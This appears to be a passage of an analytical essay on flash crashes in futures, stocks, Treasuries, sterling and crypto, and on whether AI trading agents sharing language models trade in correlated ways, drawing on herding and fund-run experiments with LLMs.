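| Market Makers | 179 | 10.5% | 9.0% |
| Opportunistic Traders | 5,808 | 30.8% | 40.1% |
| Fundamental Buyers | 1,263 | 11.9% | 12.0% |
| Fundamental Sellers | 1,276 | 12.1% | 10.0% |
| Small Traders | 6,880 | 0.5% | 0.3% |

Total volume more than doubled on 6 May, so the fast traders' smaller share still meant more trading than on the days before.

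Kyle (2014), in *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, puts the half-life of the fast traders' positions at about two minutes. The published regressions imply a similar half-life of 138 seconds, since these traders shed about 0.5% of their position every second, other things equal.

The regressions also allow a rare direct test of horizon compression, because they compare the crash with calmer trading. While the price was falling, the estimated rate for fast traders rose from 0.5% to 0.7% a second, a difference that chance could easily explain. Their horizons were already extremely short and didn't measurably shrink. For the Market Makers, the rate rose from 0.5% to 1.2% a second, which would cut the half-life to about a minute, but that change isn't statistically significant either. In fact, they held the contracts they had bought early in the fall until after the pause.

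During the crash, the Market Makers were slower to buy when the price fell. Normally, for each fall of one tick (a quarter of an index point), they bought about 15 contracts within the same second. During the crash they bought about one, sold about 11 in the next second and did more of their buying several seconds later. The significant changes add up to nearly zero, so as a group they seem to have delayed buying more than they withdrew. A delay of a few seconds matters because the price can fall 1.7% in 15 seconds.

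Neither group could have held the market up for long, because the two together never held more than 6,000 contracts, while fundamental sellers sold about 30,000 more contracts than fundamental buyers bought during the fall. In an earlier draft, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2011) conclude that fast traders could neither have caused nor have prevented the fall without trading very differently, though their sales made it worse. In the 2017 version, they draw no causal conclusion from how fast traders' positions and prices moved together.

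### Buyers who arrived late

From 2:32 until the pause, fundamental sellers sold more than 80,000 contracts net and fundamental buyers bought about 50,000. Over the next 22 minutes each side traded about 110,000. Per minute, that is roughly:

| Contracts per minute | During the fall | During the recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Net sales by fundamental sellers | 5,900 | 4,900 |
| Net purchases by fundamental buyers | 3,700 | 4,900 |

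Selling slowed by about a sixth, and buying sped up by about a third. The mutual fund's program provides even stronger evidence. It sold about 35,000 contracts in the thirteen minutes of the fall. After the pause, while the price was rising, it sold the other 40,000 in five or six minutes, nearly three times as fast.

The price recovered without the sellers having to stop. This is the pattern to expect when long-horizon buyers are too slow, and it is the best evidence in the episode that a market needs traders with longer horizons. Gary Gensler, then chairman of the CFTC, made the same point at a conference, where he said the order needed buyers "willing to hold the position at least for more than a few seconds" (quoted in Euromoney's *Securities trading*).

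There is much less evidence for Peters's further claim that horizons shrink under stress. The mutual fund sold futures to hedge shares it owned, which reduces risk without selling the shares. Fundamental Sellers did sell about 15 times as much as in the same minutes of the previous three days, and some of them may have been long-term investors who lost their nerve. But the categories can't show this, because Fundamental Sellers include both investors who had meant to hold for ten years but sold at 2:44 and traders who had planned for a week to sell that afternoon.

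It is also unclear how many of the late buyers were slow and how many were wary. The joint report describes them as "either unable or unwilling" to supply enough bids. An investor who sees the whole market drop 3% in four minutes with no obvious news has a good reason to wait, because somebody may know something she doesn't. She might even doubt the long-term outlook, as Peters suggests, but if that doubt only stops her from buying, it isn't horizon compression.

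A theory with fixed horizons also explains the episode. Kirilenko and colleagues cite a model by Huang and Wang in which being present in a market all day is costly, so market makers always choose to carry little risk. This reluctance becomes visible only when an unusually large sale exceeds their capacity and the price must fall far enough to attract other buyers.

### What the five-second pause did

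The exchange's computers paused trading because the next trade would have been 6.5 points below the last, exceeding the six-point limit. During the pause, traders could enter, change and cancel orders, but no orders could execute. This let new bids accumulate, whereas before the pause sellers had filled each bid as soon as it arrived. An auction then set the reopening price.

CME Group, which runs the exchange, told officials that the pause had helped the recovery, and pointed out that the E-mini stopped falling at that moment while the stock market kept falling. CME designed the pause and had an interest in its success. The comparison is also imperfect, because many firms that normally make markets in individual stocks were switching off their systems at about the same time. Still, the timing gives the claim some support, since the E-mini's price had dropped six points in the second before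 the pause and was climbing within ten seconds after the pause began.

Those five seconds were too short for a pension fund committee to meet and decide to buy, so the buyers who came must already have been watching the market, either themselves or through programs. At least some of them kept what they had bought until the end of the day, combining a short decision interval with a longer investment horizon. For a few minutes on 6 May, the market had too few traders who could both react in a second and hold for years, although it had plenty who could do one or the other.

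### The order and the divided market

The order itself may have been partly to blame. The same mutual fund company had sold as many contracts at least once in the previous twelve months. That time it combined manual trading with programs that took account of price and time as well as volume, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell, compared with about 20 minutes for the same number on 6 May. The joint report therefore warns about automated orders that ignore price.

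*Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes* uses 2010 as one of five cases in which a sale that looked modest was far outside the normal range. It proposes a market's own "business time" as the measure, in place of days and hours. The 75,000 contracts were only about 3% of the average daily volume over the previous three days, but they were worth one and a half times as much as all the bids in the E-mini's order book at 2:30.

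This explains the start of the fall well and does not require anyone's horizon to have changed. It explains the recovery less well, since the same program sold much faster then and the price still rose. How aggressively the program sold is also disputed. According to Kirilenko and colleagues, the data firm Nanex argued that the seller never sold directly into existing bids, whereas a study by Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of its orders were market orders, which do sell into existing bids.

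Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The flash crash*, put more weight on how trading in the S&P 500 is split between markets. Investors can buy the index through E-mini futures, through the exchange-traded fund SPY, or share by share. Arbitrageurs normally keep the prices in line. When the E-mini becomes slightly cheaper than SPY, they buy the E-mini and sell SPY, so a large seller of futures can in effect sell to buyers of SPY too. If the arbitrage breaks down, the seller can sell only to buyers in the futures market. Menkveld and Yueshen find signs that this happened on 6 May, though they call their evidence suggestive.

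On this account, the missing buyers may have been in another market rather than slow or frightened. Consistent with this, SPY still had about a quarter of its bids when the E-mini had lost more than 99% of its own. But those bids were equivalent to only 1,200 E-mini contracts. Perfect arbitrage between the two markets would have given the seller bids for about 2,250 contracts in total, less than the program sold in an average minute during the fall. Trading firms also told investigators that they were still buying the E-mini and selling SPY or shares at the time. A breakdown in arbitrage probably made the fall worse and may have slowed the arrival of new bids, but few bids were left in SPY by 2:45.

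Arbitrage is also limited because it moves selling pressure to another market, where someone still has to hold what the arbitrageurs sell. The Opportunistic Traders bought most of the contracts that fundamental buyers didn't, and many of these traders probably sold shares or SPY at the same time.

### Market makers who left the stock market

A second crisis began in individual stocks at about the time the E-mini was starting to recover. Many of the firms that normally quote stock prices had programmed their systems to stop when prices moved beyond set thresholds. When the systems stopped, staff had to decide whether to resume trading. They worried that the prices were errors, that exchanges would later cancel some of their trades and leave them with unwanted positions, or that something terrible had happened that they hadn't heard about. Some firms quoted wider spreads or smaller amounts,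 and a significant number withdrew completely.

The consequences for individual shares were much stranger than in the futures market. Retail investors had left stop-loss orders, which become orders to sell at any price once a share falls to a set level. With the real bids gone, some of these orders met "stub quotes", prices such as one cent that market makers post only to meet a formal duty to quote. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at least 60% away from the 2:40 price, and the exchanges cancelled them that evening. The worst of the damage was brief and limited to a small fraction of trading, as over 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 changed hands within 10% of the 2:40 price.

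According to CME Group, shares in the consulting firm Accenture traded at one cent at 2:47:54, more than two minutes after the E-mini had begun to recover. The New York Stock Exchange had already slowed its own trading in Accenture, but orders went to other exchanges with fewer bids. Orders could not avoid the five-second pause in the E-mini this way, because the contract traded on only one exchange.

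Stop-loss orders shorten effective horizons, but they normally execute close to their trigger price. Sales that would have brought a small loss went through at a penny only because market makers were absent.

Each firm had a sensible reason to stop trading at its threshold, and the departure of any one would hardly have mattered. They left together because they were watching the same prices and had built similar rules. These shared rules produced a crash in some stocks without requiring the market makers to change how long they held anything.

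### Fast traders in other extreme moves

A single flash crash can't show how fast traders usually behave when prices move sharply. *High Frequency Trading and Extreme Price Movements* (Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues, 2018) used NASDAQ data from 2008 and 2009 to study the largest 0.1% of ten-second price changes. On average, fast traders supplied liquidity during these moves by trading against slower traders' heavy buying or selling. But when several stocks made extreme moves at once, fast traders took more liquidity than they supplied. There was little sign that fast traders caused the extreme moves.

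A likely reason is that a firm holding too much of one falling stock can offset the risk with other stocks, but not when they all fall together. The E-mini tracks the stocks of 500 companies, so Brogaard and colleagues would expect fast traders to help least when it falls. The fast traders' sale of 2,000 contracts between 2:41 and 2:44 is consistent with that expectation.

The study covers only trading on NASDAQ's own exchanges. Kirilenko and colleagues note that by late 2010 these handled only about a third of trading in NASDAQ-listed stocks, so a firm that appeared to be buying there may have been selling elsewhere. The E-mini data don't have this gap, but they cover only four days.

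### Treasuries in 2014 and sterling in 2016

On 15 October 2014, the yield on ten-year US government bonds fell by 0.16 percentage points and rebounded between 9:33 and 9:45 in the morning, with no news to explain the move. In price terms, this was a flash rally of roughly 1.4%, which would be small for a share but was very large for twelve minutes of trading in the world's most liquid bond market.

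Five American agencies investigated the Treasury rally and reported in 2015 that they had found no single cause. The order book had thinned before the sharpest move. Banks that deal in bonds widened their spreads, while fast trading firms kept quoting near the current price but for smaller amounts. Market makers had therefore partly withdrawn, and long-term holders of Treasuries didn't sell quickly enough, even though they could have got an unusually good price. A rally doesn't easily fit the usual version of the horizon account, in which frightened investors sell what they own. Traders who had bet on higher yields may have closed those bets early, which would be a form of horizon compression, but the public evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on quotes.

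Sterling fell by about 9% against the dollar within minutes on 7 October 2016 and soon regained much of the loss. It was shortly after midnight in London and early morning in Asia, when few dealers trade sterling. The Bank for International Settlements published the official analysis in 2017. Some of the selling came from stop-loss orders and from dealers who had sold currency options and, to stay hedged, had to sell more sterling as it fell. These sales were automatic, much like those of portfolio insurers in 1987.

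A pause seems to have done harm in the 2016 sterling crash. The fall triggered a halt in sterling futures in Chicago, but currency trading continued elsewhere, and some firms that used the futures price to guide their own quotes stopped quoting. The 2010 pause in the E-mini, by contrast, stopped trading in the market where prices were being set and gave buyers time.

The sterling event is the clearest case of slow buyers because it happened at night in Britain. British companies and pension funds that would gladly have exchanged dollars for sterling at a 9% discount were closed, but their investment horizons had not shortened.

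### Crypto liquidations since 2020

Crypto markets have far more of these events. In *Behavioral Prior Elicitation via LLM for Heterogeneous-Agent Bitcoin Flash-Crash Simulation*, Pham, Ngo and colleagues (2026) searched for falls of more than 3% within five minutes in Bitcoin perpetual futures, which are leveraged contracts with no expiry date. They found 66 between June 2020 and the end of 2024, more than one a month. The price then recovered at least half of the loss in only 43 cases. A trader would not have been able to tell these from the other 23 during the first few minutes, so a cautious buyer has good reason to wait.

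The largest wave of forced sales came on 10 October 2025, after President Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods. Bitcoin fell from about $122,000 to below $105,000, and many smaller coins fell much further. Within a day, exchanges had forcibly closed more than $19 billion of leveraged positions held by about 1.6 million traders, according to the data firm CoinGlass.

The margin-buffer formula shows why so many traders were forced out. If an exchange requires a maintenance margin of 1%, a 14% fall liquidates anyone who bought near the top with leverage of seven or more. Leverage of ten or twenty is common on crypto exchanges. These traders may have intended to hold for months, but liquidation ended their effective horizons that evening.

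Some traders who had been right about the fall lost their positions too. When an exchange can't sell a failed trader's position at a price that covers the losses, it may close profitable positions on the other side, a procedure called auto-deleveraging. Suppose a fund owns Bitcoin and has sold an equal amount of futures as a hedge. If the exchange closes the profitable futures, the fund is left with unhedged Bitcoin in a crashing market and may well sell it too. Auto-deleveraging thus spread the shortened horizon from losing traders to winning ones.

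The tariff threat was real news, so part of the fall was probably justified, and Bitcoin regained only some of its loss by the next day. Some smaller coins fell and rebounded too violently for news to be the main explanation. Thin order books must have contributed, but without account-level records like those for the E-mini, it is difficult to tell whether market makers withdrew their bids or forced sales used them up.

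### How the episodes compare

| Episode | Holders shortened their horizons | Market makers left | Long-horizon traders were too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-mini, 6 May 2010 | No clear evidence | Partly; many hesitated or hit their limits | Main cause of the depth of the fall |
| Individual US stocks, 6 May 2010 | Through stop-loss orders | Main cause | Yes, for some minutes |
| US Treasuries, 15 October 2014 | Possibly, among traders betting on higher yields | Partly | Yes, as sellers |
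| Sterling, 7 October 2016 | Through stop-loss orders | Yes | Yes, because of the hour |
| Crypto, 10 October 2025 | Main cause, through forced liquidation | Probably | Probably |

Horizon compression is the main cause only in the crypto market, where leverage was highest and the compression worked through liquidation rules. None of these episodes is good evidence of the change Peters describes, in which unconstrained long-term investors lose faith in their information and start to trade like day traders. That change might take days or weeks, which would be too slow to show up in a flash crash.

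The official reports on the 2010, 2014 and 2016 crashes don't mention AI trading agents, since the crashes happened years before language-model agents existed. The common explanations for the October 2025 crash are leverage, thin order books and the exchanges' fixed rules. An agent's part in a future crash could be hard to detect because an audit trail like the E-mini's identifies accounts but not the software behind them. Dedicated accounts for agents, such as Robinhood's, would make detection easier.

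An AI agent could also be the kind of buyer that was missing in 2010, since it can watch prices around the clock and still hold what it buys for years. Its instructions and how its model interprets a falling market would determine whether it bought at 2:45 p.m., with the price down 6% and no explanation in the news.

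## Whether automated traders decide alike

One AI agent buying during a flash crash would hardly affect the price, but ten thousand could stop the fall if they all bought, or deepen it if they all sold. Their effect depends heavily on how often they make the same decision and why.

### Four routes to the same order

Suppose a share falls from $100 to $94 in a morning, and 1,000 agents that had planned to hold it for years each sell 100 shares. They may have herded. In that case, each agent had its own reasons to value the share at $115, but it saw heavy selling, inferred that the sellers knew something, and set its own estimate aside. They may instead have acted on common information, such as a news report that the company had lost its largest customer, with each agent working out for itself that the share was now worth $80.

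A common rule would also make the agents sell together, for example if every owner had switched on a setting that sells when the market's volatility doubles. Or the agents may share a language model that tends to treat an unexplained fall as a reason to sell. All 1,000 could then sell together even though their owners wrote different instructions, the agents read different articles, and no rule required them to sell.

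The order book receives sell orders for 100,000 shares in every case, but the agents behave differently afterwards. An agent that sold because it now values the share at $80 has changed its view of the company but not its horizon. It might buy the share back at $75 and keep it for ten years. Common information therefore doesn't normally make agents change their horizons together, although Peters suggests that news could do so if it makes the whole long-term outlook hard to judge.

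Common rules are the most reliable cause of shorter horizons across many agents. A shared volatility rule ends every agent's effective horizon at the same moment and may keep the agents out of the market until it calms down. Herding can also shorten horizons, but in sequence, because one agent has to sell before others can follow. A shared model could shorten the horizons agents intend even if they had no contact and no rule in common, so a supervisor who read all 1,000 agents' instructions wouldn't find the cause.

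Real episodes will mix the effects of a shared model and shared news, because agents running on the same model may also read the same headline. Machines already seem to react to common information very quickly. According to the IMF's *Artificial Intelligence Can Make Markets More Efficient—and More Volatile* (2024), since 2017 the move in American share prices 15 seconds after the Federal Reserve publishes its minutes has more consistently matched the direction of the move after 15 minutes. Before then, the two looked unrelated. In this case, a fast common reaction seems to have moved prices in the right direction.

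### The effective number of independent traders

When traders decide independently, some buy while others sell, so most of their orders cancel out, but less cancels out when their orders are correlated. A formula gives the number of independent traders whose average action would vary as much as the actual group's.

Let each of N traders take an action with variance s², such as buying or selling one share, and let r be the average correlation between two traders. The variance of their average action adds up N variances of s² and N(N − 1) covariances of r × s², and divides the total by N²:

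variance of the average = s² × (1 + (N − 1)r) ÷ N

For n uncorrelated traders, the variance of the average is s² ÷ n. Setting the two equal gives

n = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)r)

| Actual traders | Effective number, r = 0.1 | Effective number, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 10.0 | 2.0 |

As N grows, the effective number of independent traders approaches 1 ÷ r, because adding traders averages out their individual variation but not the variation they share. If r were 0.1, the more than 150,000 Robinhood customers with agentic accounts would count as ten independent traders.

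When agents' decisions are correlated, their orders leave a larger net imbalance. If 10,000 independent agents each buy or sell one share at random, the imbalance is typically about 100 shares. If the correlation r between any two agents' decisions is 0.1, the typical imbalance is about 3,200 shares, and if r is 0.5, it is about 7,100. A market maker who could easily absorb an imbalance of 100 shares might be bankrupted by one of 7,100.

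Agents' decisions can have a low average correlation even if the agents all act alike in a crash. Suppose they act independently on 95% of days and all sell together on the other 5%. Their average correlation is about 0.05, which implies 20 independent traders, but on the day of a crash there is in effect only one. A regulator who estimated the correlation from a calm year could be falsely reassured.

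The formula also doesn't account for whether traders buy or sell. A hundred pension funds that always buy after a 6% fall have an effective number close to one, but they would steady the market. A researcher has to know what the traders agree on to judge whether their correlation is dangerous.

### Correlated algorithms in currency markets

Currency trading offers unusually good evidence on trading algorithms, because EBS, a platform where dealers trade with one another, recorded whether a person or a computer placed each order. *Rise of the Machines* (Chaboud, Chiquoine and colleagues, 2014) used these records to study the euro-dollar, dollar-yen and euro-yen markets. EBS first allowed algorithms in 2003, and by the end of 2007 a computer was on at least one side of nearly 60% of trading in euro-dollar and dollar-yen, and about 80% in euro-yen.

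The researchers couldn't see the programs' code, so they inferred how similar the strategies were from who traded with whom. Two programs with the same strategy buy at the same time and sell at the same time, so they can't trade with each other. If programs post 40% of the quotes and place 40% of the orders that accept quotes, random matching would put programs on both sides of 16% of trades (0.4 × 0.4). A lower share suggests that the programs tend to buy or sell at the same time.

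Chaboud and colleagues found that in all three markets, computers traded with each other less than they would have if matched at random. In the euro-dollar market, this was true on every day they studied in 2006 and 2007. They concluded that algorithms probably used less diverse strategies than people did.

The method may overstate how alike the programs were, because two programs with quite different strategies could also trade little with each other. For example, a program that looks for out-of-date quotes will trade mostly with people, since other computers update their quotes faster.

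As far as the data can show, volatility did not rise as a result. A simple regression links more algorithmic trading to higher volatility, but volatile days may themselves attract algorithms or drive them away. Chaboud and colleagues therefore used an instrument, the share of trading floors equipped for algorithmic trading. Equipping a floor probably takes months, so it can't be a reaction to one volatile day. With this instrument, every estimate was negative, though most were statistically indistinguishable from zero. The effect was small in any case. In euro-dollar, a rise of 1.5 percentage points in the algorithms' share, a typical monthly change, would lower annualised volatility from about 6.8% to 6.7%.

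The algorithms also kept trading through the release of the US jobs report, a regular source of turbulence. Their share of market-making dipped slightly in the minute of the release and rose over the following hour.

Correlation did so little harm partly because some of the shared strategies correct prices. If a euro costs $1.40 and a dollar costs 120 yen, a euro should cost 168 yen. When it costs 168.1, every program that watches the three rates will sell euros for yen, and their sales close the gap. In a later version of the study, Chaboud and colleagues found that more correlation among algorithms was associated with fewer such gaps. They found no significant link between that correlation and the short-term patterns in returns that indicate excess volatility.

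Events on 16 August 2007, shortly after the losses at quantitative funds, were less benign. Many funds had borrowed yen at low interest to buy currencies that paid more, a strategy called the carry trade. The yen rose sharply against the dollar at around 6 a.m. and noon in New York, and both times computers as a group were selling dollars aggressively, mostly to people. People initiated more trades than computers did, but their purchases and sales nearly cancelled out, as the formula predicts for a group with a low r. In the afternoon, people bought dollars on balance and the yen gave back part of its rise.

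This looks like horizon compression by machines, since funds were rushing to close positions they would otherwise have kept. However, the yen had jumped by about 7% in a single day in October 1998, when there were no algorithms on the platform. The crowded trade seems to have mattered more than whether people or algorithms were unwinding it.

The published version concludes that the correlation didn't harm the market, "at least not on average". The qualification matters because the instrument changes only once a month, so the method can detect a general rise in volatility but could easily miss a few half-hours of extreme volatility in two years.

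### Language models in a herding experiment

We can infer little from programs with fixed rules about how language models treat other traders' orders. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee (2026) tested this directly. They gave four models an experiment from a 2009 study by Cipriani and Guarino and compared them with 32 participants in that study who worked for financial institutions in London.

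In the experiment, eight traders take turns in random order to buy one unit of an asset, sell one unit or do nothing. The asset will turn out to be worth either 0 or 100, with equal chances. Each trader gets a private signal that is right 70% of the time, and can see the price and all earlier trades. Before learning the signal, each trader states what she would do if it were good and if it were bad. A trader who would sell in both cases is ignoring her own information. She is herding if most earlier trades were sales, and a contrarian if most were purchases.

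In one version of the game, the price fully reflects earlier trades, so traders always do best to follow their own signals. In another, herding can be profitable because the market maker sees only a 15% chance of any news and so adjusts the price slowly, while traders with a signal know that there is news. For example, after four purchases, one sale and one pass, the price is only 62. The earlier trades are such strong evidence of good news that even a trader with a bad signal should expect the asset to be worth 83, so she should buy.

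The results for this second version were:

| | People | Language models | Models told when herding pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions that followed the private signal | 51% | 97% | 19% |
| Decisions that followed the herd | about 6% | 0% | 47% |
| Decisions where herding would have paid | 40% | 37% | 82% |

Hansen and Lee estimated the figure for herding among people because the original study didn't report it in this form. In the version where herding is never profitable, the models followed their signal in 61% of decisions and people did so in 46%. The models again never herded.

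The models avoided herding largely because they ignored the other traders. In the example with the price at 62, Claude 3.7 Sonnet used only the signal's accuracy to calculate a value of 70 with a good signal and 30 with a bad one. Ignoring the other traders also made some models contrarian, though for a poor reason. In one session the price had dropped to about 15 after a run of sales, and two agents chose to buy even on a bad signal because they calculated a value of 30.

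Whenever herding was profitable in theory, the prompts that produced it stated explicitly that it was optimal to follow the herd and buy, or sell, regardless of the signal. With that instruction, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 herded in 75% of decisions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 40%, and Amazon's Nova Pro in none. Real owners don't know when herding is profitable, but they could easily tell an agent to follow the trend, and the experiment suggests that some models would obey and others wouldn't.

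Hansen and Lee also simulated longer markets using these decisions. After 100 rounds with the instructed models, the price was within 0.13 of the asset's true value in three-quarters of the runs. In the worst run, it was off by 99.99 because traders had herded on a false signal. Sensible herding can thus make prices more accurate most of the time but occasionally cause large errors.

Despite the models' low herding rates, two agents with the same signal would nearly always have made the same trade, because 97% of the models' decisions followed the signal. Their trades differed only because the experiment gave them separate signals. When two traders each follow a separate signal that is right 70% of the time, the correlation between their trades is 0.16, and even a huge group is equivalent to about six independent traders. If they all follow one signal from the same data feed, the correlation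 is 1, and they are all wrong 30% of the time. People followed their signals only half the time, so their trades would have varied more under a shared signal. Hansen and Lee acknowledge that markets could become more correlated if traders use AI to interpret the news.

The clearest evidence on shared models came from changing the signal colours. Hansen and Lee replaced the original white and blue signals with red for good and green for bad, against the usual meaning, and the models chose exactly the wrong trade in a quarter of all decisions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet caused this by getting every decision backwards, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet was unaffected. Agents running the older model would all have bought on bad news without any herding, and agents running the newer model could have traded against them.

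Giving the agents different personas did little to vary their decisions. Hansen and Lee told some agents that greed and fear partly drove them, and others that they were professional traders or rule-following robo-advisers, but the results were similar. The models' explanations suggest that they did not use these profiles. Robinhood's customers may therefore not create much variety by writing their own instructions, although an instruction such as "never sell before 2035" is much more specific than a personality.

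All four models date from 2024 or early 2025. Newer ones may take better account of other traders' orders, which would make them herd more when herding is profitable, and correlation between models may also rise with capability. The experiment also can't show whether horizons shorten, because each trader acts only once and starts with no holdings, so a sale can't cut short a planned holding period.

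### Early withdrawals from a fund

An investor who withdraws early from a fund, but could have stayed until its investments matured, is a closer match to a shortened horizon. *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, gives AI investors this choice.

The fund has 50 investors with one share each, and 30 of them can withdraw early. Anyone who does gets 1. The fund has to sell assets at a discount to pay them, so each withdrawal costs it 1.25. If W investors withdraw, those who stay each get

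2θ × (50 − 1.25W) ÷ (50 − W)

where θ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the fund's investments are doing. An investor's best choice depends on θ and sometimes on the others:

| θ | Payoff from staying if nobody else leaves | Payoff from staying if the other 29 leave | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.59 | Leave |
| 0.60 | 1.20 | 0.79 | Depends on the others |
| 0.80 | 1.60 | 1.05 | Stay |

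Between about 0.50 and 0.76, a run can therefore make leaving the better choice. At 0.60, leaving is better than staying if more than 20 others leave, and worse if fewer do.

Anand and colleagues compared two types of investor. One was a Q-learning program, the kind used in the Wharton simulations, which learned by trial and error over 500,000 rounds. The other was a language model, DeepSeek's R1-0528, which read a description of the game and reasoned its way to a decision. The 30 language-model investors were separate copies of that model with the same prompt.

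Both types left when θ was very low and stayed when it was high. In between, all 30 Q-learning programs left when θ was below about 0.56 and stayed when it was above, as if each expected every other investor to be equally likely to stay or leave. The programs therefore shared the same horizon response. However, they had trained together for the whole experiment, and programs that rival firms train separately may not end up with the same threshold.

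At a θ of 0.55, the language-model investors split. Some stayed because they expected the others to see that everyone gains by staying. Others left because they expected the rest to play safe, assumed that half would leave, or prepared for the worst. The researchers had turned the model's randomness setting to zero, so only tiny numerical differences between runs remained. These were enough to lead identical copies to reason differently, because the problem has several defensible solutions and the prompt didn't favour any of them.

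So copies of the same model don't always make the same decision, but their decisions varied most when the right answer was unclear. All the copies left when θ was 0.45, and they would presumably all leave in a crash too if the news were bad enough to make the right choice clear.

### Why the learning programs panicked

In a second version of the game, the fund paid its full return with probability θ and nothing otherwise, which left the average payoff unchanged. The language-model investors calculated the average and behaved almost exactly as before. The Q-learning programs now tended to leave even when θ was as high as 0.80, where staying is better whatever the others do.

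The cause is how the programs learn from each payoff, which here gets a weight of one-tenth in the updated estimate. Suppose θ is 0.80, everyone is staying, and a program correctly values staying at 1.6. Each failure multiplies that estimate by 0.9, so five failures in a row lower it to 0.94, below the guaranteed payoff of 1 from leaving. The chance of such a streak is only about one in 3,000, but there are many chances for one to occur in half a million rounds.

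Once the program has switched to leaving, it receives the good payoffs from staying that would correct its estimate only when it experiments, which it does less and less as training goes on. Its departure also lowers the payoff for those who stay, which pushes them towards leaving too. Anand and colleagues call this the "hot stove effect", after Mark Twain's remark about a cat that, once burned, won't sit even on a cold stove.

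Slower learning delayed the programs' exit but didn't remove its cause. Making losses smaller worked better: when a failed fund paid back 0.75 instead of nothing, with the average return held constant, the programs no longer left when staying was clearly better, at least within the training period. A trading program that learns from its own results could therefore develop a short horizon from a few bad crashes, even if holding on pays well on average. This could happen without the doubt about the future that shortens horizons among Peters's investors, because these programs have no view of the future.

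How much the language-model investors' decisions varied depended on the information they received. When each received a slightly different private estimate of θ, they all used the same kind of rule, leaving if the estimate fell below a cutoff. At a θ of 0.55, 16 left and 14 stayed, but only because their estimates differed. The Q-learning programs also split when they received noisy private estimates, and more of them left than theory predicts.

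When Anand and colleagues removed all mention of funds and redemptions and called the choices Action A and Action B, fewer language-model investors chose the equivalent of leaving. The researchers suspect that training on human feedback makes models more cautious about money. If so, every agent built on such a model would be slightly more inclined to leave, whatever its owner's instructions, and this shared bias would not average out across a large group.

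The study used a single language model and compared it with theory instead of people, so it can't show whether human investors would have run sooner. Agents that leave in the study also get a fixed price and never return. In a real market, early sellers push the price down for later ones, and how long they stay out is part of the question about investment horizons.

### Turnover, patience and planned holding periods

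The IMF reports that exchange-traded funds that use AI to choose their holdings turn them over about once a month, while a typical actively managed share fund takes much more than a year. Several of the AI-driven funds traded even more during the market turmoil of March 2020.

The rise in AI-driven funds' turnover in March 2020 is weak evidence that they shortened their horizons together. Turnover also rises when clients withdraw money, or when a fund swaps one share for another while staying fully invested. Many ordinary funds also traded more that month. A proper test would check whether the AI-driven funds' turnover rose more than that of similar funds, and whether they sold the same shares on the same days. The AI-driven funds were also tiny. The IMF put their combined assets at less than $1 billion in 2024, and those operating in 2020 used older machine-learning methods rather than today's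 agents.

The figure for calm markets may be more important. It implies an average holding period of about a month, compared with two years for the median institution in Cella and colleagues' study. If such funds replaced slower ones on a large scale, the market would lose patient buyers before any crisis began, even if no investor shortened its horizon.

An agent's patience is separate from its turnover. Economists measure patience through time discounting, which is how much less someone values a later payment than an immediate one. A person who values $100 today and $110 in a year equally has a discount rate of 10%. A researcher could give a model many such choices, then repeat them after showing it a page of news about a market crash. If the discount rate jumped from 10% to 40% in every copy of the model, a shared model could shorten horizons by itself. A steady rate would be only partly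 reassuring, because a patient agent may still sell if it is loss-averse or predicts that the price will keep falling. Hansen and Lee cite studies that have found both risk aversion and loss aversion in language models.

Neither Hansen and Lee nor Anand and colleagues recorded how long an agent planned to hold an asset. To test this directly, researchers could give several hundred agents a portfolio and a five-year mandate, and have each agent record daily when it expects to sell each holding. After a few weeks, half the agents would see prices fall by 10% with no news about the companies, while the other half would see an ordinary week. The difference between the two groups' changes in planned holding periods would measure horizon compression. The spread of changes among the agents that saw prices fall would show whether they responded alike.

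The researcher could then remove the sources of similarity one at a time by hiding other traders' orders, giving the agents different news, switching off their loss limits, or running them on several models. If the agents' investment horizons all fell from five years to one month when they ran on a single model, but fell by widely varying amounts when they ran on six, the shared model would be the likely cause of the similarity. Since agents can misstate their reasons, the test should also record what they sell and how many days pass before they buy again. Professional fund managers with the same mandate would be a useful comparison group, because they too may abandon a five-year plan after a bad week.

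## Simulated markets filled with similar AI agents

When an agent sells, the price drops a little, and the lower price affects every agent's next decision. Experiments in which each agent decides only once don't capture this feedback, so several researchers have put language-model agents into simulated markets. These markets are simple, and hardly any give the agents an investment horizon. They are therefore better evidence on whether similar agents deepen a price fall than on whether agents shorten their horizons together.

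### How similar the models' trades are

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, split each trade into two parts:

trade = λ × (true value − price) + remainder

The corrective part, λ times the gap between the asset's true value and its price, pushes the price towards the true value. If the price is $100, the true value is $120 and λ is 1.5, the corrective part is a purchase of 30 shares. If the agent buys only 22, the remainder is −8, perhaps because the price has been falling or an analyst was pessimistic.

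Because the remainders are correlated, the variance of their average can't fall below r × s², where s² is the variance of a single remainder and r is the average correlation between remainders. Correlation limits the effective number of independent traders in the same way.

Ross and colleagues estimated r by giving seven models 64 scenarios that varied the gap, the recent trend, volatility and analysts' views. They averaged five answers per model in each scenario, removed the corrective part, and compared the remainders for all 21 pairs of models. The floor was 0.010, against a variance of 0.021 for a single model. That implies an average correlation of about 0.48, so even a very large number of such models would be equivalent to only about two independent ones.

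Pairs of more capable models had more similar remainders. Ross and colleagues measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and with ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on models' answers. Both measures predicted the correlation between two models' remainders, but whether the models came from the same company made no significant difference. Ross and colleagues infer that using models from more companies wouldn't remove the main source of similarity.

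This evidence is weaker than 21 independent pairs would be, because each model appears in six of the pairs. The two measures of capability also rank some models differently. Of the eight models the paper lists, GPT-5.4 nano is third on Chatbot Arena and second from last on MMLU-Pro.

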